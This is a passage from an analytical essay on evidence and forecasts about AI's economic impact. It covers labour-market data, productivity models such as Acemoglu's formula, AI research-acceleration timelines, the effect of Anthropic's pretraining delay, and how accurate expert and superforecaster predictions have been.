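Stable wages are weak evidence that demand for labour has held up. If a firm has five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000, its average salary is $75,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $81,000 without anyone getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that base pay had adjusted much less than employment.

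### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centres

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report in which researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US looked for effects of AI on office work as a whole. They calculated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the white-collar shortfall to people not being hired rather than to layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021 in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

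The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs depends on the slope of the trend it extends. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have 33.4 million if the earlier trend had continued. If that trend overstates growth since 2019 by half a percentage point a year, the gap shrinks by about 1.1 million. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports these explanations, since white-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have reorganised around it. AI may have become the main cause later, but we can't tell from a single total.

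RAISE US also has a stake in the question. It exists because its founders expect AI to displace workers, though that doesn't make the calculation wrong. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that the organisation started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

US employers advertised 214,000 more jobs in October 2026 than in September. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports increases of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. Together these exceed the total increase, so openings in the rest of the economy must have fallen. However, the rate of hiring did not change, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative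 AI can lead employers to post more openings that they have less intention of filling. One month of data is also too little to show that the long decline in openings has ended.

Call centres are a narrower and better test, because chatbots clearly do answer routine queries. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT's launch they stalled or declined while the others kept growing, so a general slump in office work is an unlikely explanation.

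Offshoring is a more plausible rival explanation for the losses in rich countries, where the decline began. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call centre employment is still growing fast, and quotes an economist who thinks AI is helping the industry grow. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) also describes continued growth in Philippine outsourcing, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Moving jobs abroad would not by itself reduce the worldwide total, so offshoring can't fully account for Revelio's figures. But the Philippine number covers information technology and business services as well as call centres, and the sources may be counting different workers, so it is still uncertain whether call centre employment in poorer countries is rising or falling.

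The head of TaskUs, a call centre company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. The 5.3 percent fall in headcount is far smaller than that, although the latest quarter had the steepest yearly drop so far. The effects on workers who leave are already substantial. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of those who move reach better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

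### Why small aggregate effects settle little

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But these totals would barely show even a large effect on young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. An 11 percent fall in employment among these exposed young workers therefore amounts to roughly 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years.

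Small effects so far would also be compatible with large ones later if firms need time to reorganise. The economic historian Paul David made this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. When owners switched to electricity, they at first just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run some without the others, and build lighter factories on a single floor. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and the surge in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. The change was slow partly because the old factories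 still worked, so replacing them at once wasn't profitable.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* why measured productivity can fall at first when firms adopt a new technology. These firms invest money and staff time in training and redesigning work, but national accounts mostly don't count what this investment produces. Suppose a firm's 100 employees normally produce 100 units a year. In the first year of AI, ten of them spend their time redesigning the work, so the firm produces 90 units and its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The next year, all 100 use the new process and produce 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, although output is only 20 percent above its original level. Statistics therefore understate progress while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment raises output, so measured productivity follows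 a J-shaped path.

The Danish evidence fits the first part of this curve. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 43 percent of workers in the 11 occupations had employers who encouraged chatbots. Of these employers, 61 percent provided their own chatbots and 39 percent offered training. About 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Some also took on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use.

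A technology that never delivers much would look the same at this stage, however, since it also begins with costs and no measurable gains. Electrification is a famous example because it succeeded, and nobody writes histories of the productivity surge that never came. Anyone who invokes the J-curve should therefore specify what would count against it. These observations would help to distinguish slow diffusion from weak effects:

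| Observation | If diffusion is slow | If effects are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker at firms that reorganised around AI early | Pulls ahead of similar firms after some years | Stays level with similar firms |
| Staff at new firms that started out with AI | Far fewer than at older rivals for the same output | About as many |
| Output after spending on training and redesign slows | Keeps rising | Stays flat |
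| Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs when general hiring recovers | Falls further behind as more firms adopt AI | Recovers with the rest |

The first comparison is the most feasible, because Humlum and Vestergaard could repeat their analysis with later records and see whether the earliest adopters have begun to differ. The second may show a difference sooner, since new firms have no old processes to replace. Researchers could miss that difference, though, if they only follow firms that already existed. The main ADP sample, for instance, includes only firms with records for every month since January 2021.

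AI also changes faster than electric motors did. Even if chatbots had no effect on earnings by 2024, agents could have one in 2026, so each generation of the technology may need its own test. Annual studies could be too slow. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time in case very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now plan to update their main results every month.

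### Government decisions and influence over people

Parson and colleagues also expected intermediate-range impacts outside the market, such as AI taking over government decisions or gaining influence over what people think and do. There is much less evidence about these impacts, and researchers mostly measure activity rather than effects.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that 11 federal agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These figures show rapid adoption, but they count a tool that summarises documents the same as one that helps to decide who gets a benefit. They also don't show how often officials follow the AI's advice, which we would need to know to judge whether the power to decide has shifted.

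Incident databases record cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023, based on the AI Incident Database. The database's editors rely heavily on news reports, so the count rises when journalists pay more attention to AI as well as when AI does more harm. The count also doesn't adjust for how much people use AI. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, a 56 percent increase would mean fewer incidents per use. Harm that nobody notices, such as a slightly biased ranking of benefit claims, never enters the database.

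Companies' usage data cover far more activity. For example, the Anthropic Economic Index can show that people use Claude for legal drafting. But it covers only one company's products, and it can't show whether a judge relied on the draft or whether a conversation changed someone's mind.

Persuasion is the one area with large experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study is good evidence that AI can change opinions, but like a benchmark score, it measures capability.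 The participants had agreed to take part, and outside a study people may avoid political conversations with AI or hear opposing arguments from friends and other chatbots, so the experiment can't show how much AI has influenced any election.

Labour economists have monthly payroll records, rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and, in Denmark, data on which workplaces adopted it, yet they still disagree about what caused one fall in hiring. Researchers who study AI in government have nothing comparable. To study a benefits office, for example, they would need to know which decisions AI had drafted, how often officials changed the drafts, and how often claimants won on appeal before and after the office introduced AI. Agencies could start keeping these records now, but they can't easily reconstruct the earlier ones after they have switched to AI.

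## What causal models predict, and why they disagree

To estimate AI's future effects, economists and forecasters build causal models, which put a number on each step between a cause and its effect and then calculate the result. Unlike a trend line, a causal model lets people work out what would happen if one of those steps changed. Published models' predictions of AI's effect on economic growth range from an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth many times faster than today's.

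### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treated the economy as a collection of tasks and used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings on individual activities add up across an economy. In simplified form:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

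Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and make them 14.4 percent cheaper. An economy that spends $1,000 on all its tasks would then save 14.4 percent of the $46 it spends on the affected ones, or $6.62. That is a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

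Acemoglu calculated both numbers from several estimates. Using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, he estimated that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI. A study of computer vision had found that automation would be cost-effective for only 23 percent of exposed work. He applied that share to AI in general, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with writing and customer support suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent. Acemoglu thought the resulting gain was still optimistic, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and judge. Allowing for harder tasks lowered the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent.

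Some reviews give his estimate as 0.12 points a year instead. The economists Haskel and Corrado, for example, report that estimates for the next decade run from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. Their figures are for labour productivity, which usually rises by more than total factor productivity because more productive firms also buy more equipment. Dividing his estimate for total factor productivity, 0.066, by labour's share of costs, 0.535, gives 0.12 for labour productivity.

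### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimated the effect in two ways in *AI and Growth*. If AI raises productivity as much as earlier technological revolutions did, it should add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. They then used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of about 0.7 points. Karger and colleagues summarise Aghion and Bunel's estimates as 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate.

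The table shows how easily the formula produces such numbers. The two examples use invented round figures, not Aghion and Bunel's own inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Lower example | Higher example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 50% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
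| Gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

In the lower example, no input is much more than 2.5 times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply, so the result is eight times as large. Two economists who agree on the theory can therefore make very different forecasts even if they differ only moderately on each input.

Anthropic applied the same framework to data on how people use Claude and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026). These data are more recent than Acemoglu's and cover far more kinds of work. But people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with, so the savings in those conversations are probably larger than a firm would get by using AI for every task of the same type.

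Later AI systems have made three of Acemoglu's inputs outdated. The exposure scores rated language models as they stood in 2023. The 23 percent came from computer vision, where a firm typically had to pay for a system adapted to each use. One general-purpose model can now do many jobs. The 27 percent saving came from people who used an early chatbot as a helper. When an agent finishes a task alone, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with 41 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, the saving can approach the whole labour cost, minus the cost of checking the work and running the agent. Savings also grow after a firm automates a task, because the machines keep getting cheaper, and a single average doesn't capture this growth.

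Acemoglu's caution about adoption has held up better. His ten-year window is far from over, and AI's ability to do a task cheaply doesn't raise productivity until someone uses it for that task. His estimate of 0.07 points now looks too low for what AI makes possible, but it could still prove more accurate than the high estimates if firms reorganise slowly.

A more basic limit of the formula is that it gives only a one-off rise in the level of output, so growth returns to its old rate once firms have automated all the affected tasks. In a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that Karger and colleagues cite, AI raises output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, but adds less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth in the long run. Aghion and Bunel also expected the gains they estimated to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas.

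### When output feeds back into growth

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its effect on research in a single sentence. It argues that even a mild change, such as more scientific fields making advances with large amounts of computing power, could double productivity growth.

Models that include research use an equation of roughly this form:

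growth rate of technology = *R* / *A*^β

Here *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as society trains and hires researchers. If AI does the research, better technology also means more and better researchers. Suppose research effort rises with technology as *A*^*m*. Then:

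growth rate of technology = *A*^(*m* − β)

Growth accelerates if *m* is larger than β and fades if it is smaller. Suppose that each doubling of technology doubles research effort (*m* = 1) and that β is 0.5. If the first doubling takes 35 years, the next takes 25 and the one after that about 17. An infinite number of doublings would fit into 120 years, so growth must run into physical limits at some point. If β is 1.5 instead, the first three doublings take 35, 49 and 70 years, and growth fades even though AI does all the research.

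Investment provides another feedback loop. Today, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI and robots could do those people's jobs, firms could use their profits to build more of both. Doubling every input would double output, and better technology would raise it further. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2024) reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, meaning growth far above recent rates. Karger and colleagues report that the two gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledged that regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want could each prevent it.

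### The bottleneck objection

The main economic objection to such models is that the tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else. Suppose an economy needs two kinds of task in fixed proportions and spends half its resources on each. AI makes one kind cheaper and leaves the other unchanged.

| Cost of automated tasks | Total cost of the same output | Output from the same resources |
|---|---|---|
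| Unchanged | 100 | 1× |
| 10 times cheaper | 55 | 1.8× |
| 100 times cheaper | 50.5 | 1.98× |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 50.05 | 1.998× |

Output can never more than double, however good the AI becomes, and the unautomated tasks eventually take up almost all spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music become relatively more expensive as factories improve. An OECD study cited by Karger and colleagues included this effect and found that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to total factor productivity growth.

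The fixed proportions make this example severe. The limit is higher if customers or firms can replace the expensive tasks with cheap ones. It also rises as AI learns new tasks. If only a tenth of spending goes on unautomated tasks, output can rise tenfold, and if only a hundredth does, a hundredfold. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that automating office work alone would cause explosive growth, but much weaker against the claim that automating everything would. The dispute over that second claim is about how long the last tasks would take to automate.

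Many of those tasks are physical. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. To bring out this disagreement, she imagines that from 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would make each calendar year. Someone who expects laboratories, factories and permits to be the bottleneck will give a low number, and wouldn't change it much because of a benchmark score.

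Karger and colleagues found something similar when they asked experts to forecast the economy under different rates of AI progress. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about when such AI would arrive.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has applied the feedback equation to AI development. Its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to derive dates from the idea that AI speeds up AI research.

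The model takes several inputs from measured trends, including the growth of computing power and research staff at leading companies and, in its original version, METR's time horizon. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of a company's coding and gains research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding labour and chips together determine how many experiments the company can run. That number multiplied by research taste is the research effort, which improves software efficiency and so raises effective compute again.

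Even unlimited coding labour can't speed up research indefinitely in this loop, because experiments need chips. Improvements also get harder to find, as β implies. Because many of the parameters are uncertain, the forecasters run the model many times with values drawn from a plausible range. In the December version, with the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the last, so research taste alone did not produce ever-faster progress. But in 38 percent of his simulations, the doublings got faster. The forecasters took some parameters from data and guessed others. One check on the research taste estimates was a survey of 12 people.

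Changes to the models have shifted the forecasts at least as much as events have. When the group replaced the model behind its "AI 2027" scenario with the AI Futures Model, its median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Most of that shift came from a different way of modelling AI's effect on research rather than from new evidence about AI.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

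The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. It forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously assumed that METR's time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed four months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This last change was a judgement, since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough.

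In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly earlier but changed their favourite method. The new one avoids that problem by using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

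The answer depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. The same calculation gives spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound after METR's repeated trial with programmers, and September 2027 with an uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff reported in a survey.

In November, METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled moved the forecasts sharply. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

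All of the update's contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They used several methods to reach these dates. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027. Self-reported gains in staff productivity gave mid-2028. They also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and the median date in those was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later, because the simulations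 that reach 1.7 by November usually grow faster than that.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data, and most of it comes from one company. Discarding simulations also takes the 1.7-fold figure as given, although METR's range for Anthropic's overall acceleration started at 1.3. Suppose that a forecaster trusted the model's 4 percent. Suppose also that METR would report a speed-up this large 60 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. After reading METR's report, the forecaster should give the speed-up a probability of only 20 percent:

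0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2

Anyone who moved much further must have had little confidence in the 4 percent or great confidence in METR's report. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. The 2027 dates therefore come partly from a model that had just failed an important test and that they then adjusted to fit the result.

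### What a six-week delay achieves

A causal model can also help compare decisions, which a trend line can't do. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as part two of a September essay in which Amodei had called for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the delay, from November to January, would give Anthropic time to improve the new model's security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

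The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model to estimate that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. He thought the true figure was slightly higher.

The result depends mainly on research continuing during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the next model can use whatever they find. If the company had stopped research as well, the postponement would have been much closer to six weeks. The small effect also fits the statement by Anthropic's chief science officer that better algorithms have driven most recent progress. But if the next big gain requires a larger pretrained model, as the jump with Anthropic's Mythos models may have, the delay would matter more than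 estimated.

Anthropic's delay also doesn't postpone the dangerous capabilities if a competitor would have reached them first. The estimate covers only timing, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to use the weeks to make the model safer, so a two-day postponement could still be worthwhile if the security work succeeds.

Lifland found that a different policy would have more effect. Amodei had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and said that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait as an experiment. These are Lifland's median estimates of the delay:

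| Wait before each new model's use in research | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The wait slows the feedback loop and recurs with every new AI model, so the total delay can exceed the length of a single wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They consider this small, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain an extra year or two.

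Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Model, so their result isn't independent support for it. But the ranking of the two policies is probably more reliable than any of the model's dates, because it would hold whether superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2027 or 2030, as long as AI's contribution to research is the main source of acceleration.

### Modelling the people who decide

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. The model can estimate the effects of a delay, but not whether a company will choose one. Parson and colleagues proposed studying such choices directly by asking who decides to develop, train and deploy an AI system, what interests they have, what resources limit their options, and how their rivals will react.

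Their account of those interests goes well beyond profit. In 2019 several leading AI firms were rich and secure enough to fund research far from any product. They also had to attract scarce researchers, who might care more about scientific interest or technical virtuosity than sales. Some Chinese firms had a mix of commercial and state aims because of government influence. A forecaster who assumed that every developer maximised profit could therefore be wrong about what they would build, even after forecasting their capabilities accurately.

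Parson and colleagues' collection includes a game-theoretic paper by Sterbenz and Trager on how autonomous weapons affect conflicts and the escalation of crises. In an invented example of this kind of analysis, State B holds a territory that both it and State A value at 100. State A can threaten to take it, and has a 60 percent chance of winning if they fight. A war fought with soldiers causes losses of 70 for A and 50 for B. Autonomous weapons reduce those losses to 40 and 30, because fewer soldiers die, but don't change the odds. Each state compares its expected result from war with zero, which is what A gets if it backs down and B gets if it gives up the territory.

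| Who has autonomous weapons | A's result from war | B's result from war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 − 70 = −10 | 40 − 50 = −10 | A's threat would be a bluff, so A makes none |
| Only A | 60 − 40 = +20 | 40 − 50 = −10 | A threatens and B gives way |
| Only B | 60 − 70 = −10 | 40 − 30 = +10 | A makes no threat |
| Both | 60 − 40 = +20 | 40 − 30 = +10 | A threatens, B resists, and they fight |

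The same autonomous weapons lead to peace, successful coercion or war depending on who has them, so a chart of how well they perform could not distinguish these outcomes. Forecasters could also track which states have acquired the weapons and whether using them really does reduce the losses leaders face. If most of a war's losses would come from bombed cities rather than dead soldiers, autonomous weapons might reduce them too little to change anyone's decision.

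In reality, the two states could also negotiate. When neither has the weapons, both would prefer any division of the territory to a war. When both have them, A would insist on at least 20 and B on at least 10, so one side or the other would reject 30 percent of the possible divisions. An agreement is still possible, but a misjudgement about the other side's costs is more likely to prevent it.

The payoffs are invented, and real ones would be very hard to measure, so a game like this gives no date or probability. Unlike a trend, it offers a reason why a capability might lead to one outcome rather than another. A causal model can also supply some of the game's payoffs. For example, if a six-week pretraining delay sets a company's research back by only two or three days, its rivals gain little ground, so companies should find it relatively easy to agree on such delays. They might still resist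 because a delayed model reaches customers later. And if Lifland's estimate is right, the small setback that makes the delay easy to accept also means that it provides very little extra time.

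## What experts and skilled forecasters predict, and how they have scored

Many of the numbers in a causal model are guesses. Researchers can also skip the model and ask people directly what they expect AI to do. People can consider evidence that no model includes, but nobody can check their reasoning as they could an equation. The main reason to trust such forecasts is a good record on earlier ones, and for AI that record is short.

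### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Participants went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to predict well and to write explanations that improved other people's predictions. They last updated their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

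By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
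| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent tests. For the olympiad question, forecasters also had to predict the year in which AI would win gold, and that kind of question can resolve early only if the event happens early. Forecasts that put the event too early take longer to score fully.

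The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as the machines actually removed. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress because of the AI results would have made the climate forecasts worse.

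Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Assuming no change would have missed the AI results completely, but the Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which stayed on course.

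An invented example shows how such questions can outweigh the ones about AI. Suppose 34 questions are about unlikely events that don't happen, and four are about AI advances that do. Each forecast's error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A rule that gives everything a probability of zero has a total error of 4, all of it from AI. A forecaster who gives 20 percent to each unlikely event and 10 percent to each AI advance does worse overall, despite coming closer on every AI question:

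34 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.9² = 1.36 + 3.24 = 4.6

The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to who will forecast AI well.

The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that nearly everyone makes, such as expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate significantly with their views on long-run risks.

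### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a second set of forecasts, from a survey about AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
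|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

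The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those in the 2022 tournament, but they covered only a year instead of nearly three. The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read respondents' explanations and found that some had argued from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. If participants in the 2022 tournament reasoned the same way, that would help explain why AI progress surprised them while simple extrapolation did well.

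The respondents' biggest error was underestimating revenue, although they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Part of the cause was that the survey listed an outdated combined revenue of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth in the median forecast to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error. The respondents also overestimated how worried the public would become. Both questions concern society's response to AI, which the respondents predicted less well than AI's benchmark scores. Two questions are very little evidence, but they are closer to intermediate-range impacts than any of the benchmarks.

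Respondents who expected superhuman machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. The two camps can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores mean, so short-term accuracy doesn't show which camp is right. Even Cotra, who finished third of the 421, had to abandon her time horizon forecast for 2026 within two months. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

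### Economists' forecasts with and without rapid progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public how they expected AI to affect the economy. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it, and the economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Giving more weight to under-represented groups barely changed the results, but that doesn't show whether people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts think differently from their colleagues.

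The respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios, according to which would best match AI's capabilities in 2030:

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Makes rapid advances in solar cells in automated laboratories | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
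| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance software engineers | Cuts years of research to months or days | Assist in any home or factory | 14.0% |

AI software may already have passed the slow scenario. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the survey closed, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. But those tasks aren't freelance jobs, and the scenarios also include robots, which might improve at a different pace.

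The respondents then forecast the economy twice. Their unconditional forecasts took account of everything they thought might happen, including slow progress, while their conditional forecasts assumed that a particular scenario came true. These are the medians for the middle of the century, with economic growth as an annual average for 2045 to 2049:

| Group | GDP growth | GDP growth if progress is rapid | Labour force participation in 2050 | Participation if progress is rapid |
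|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
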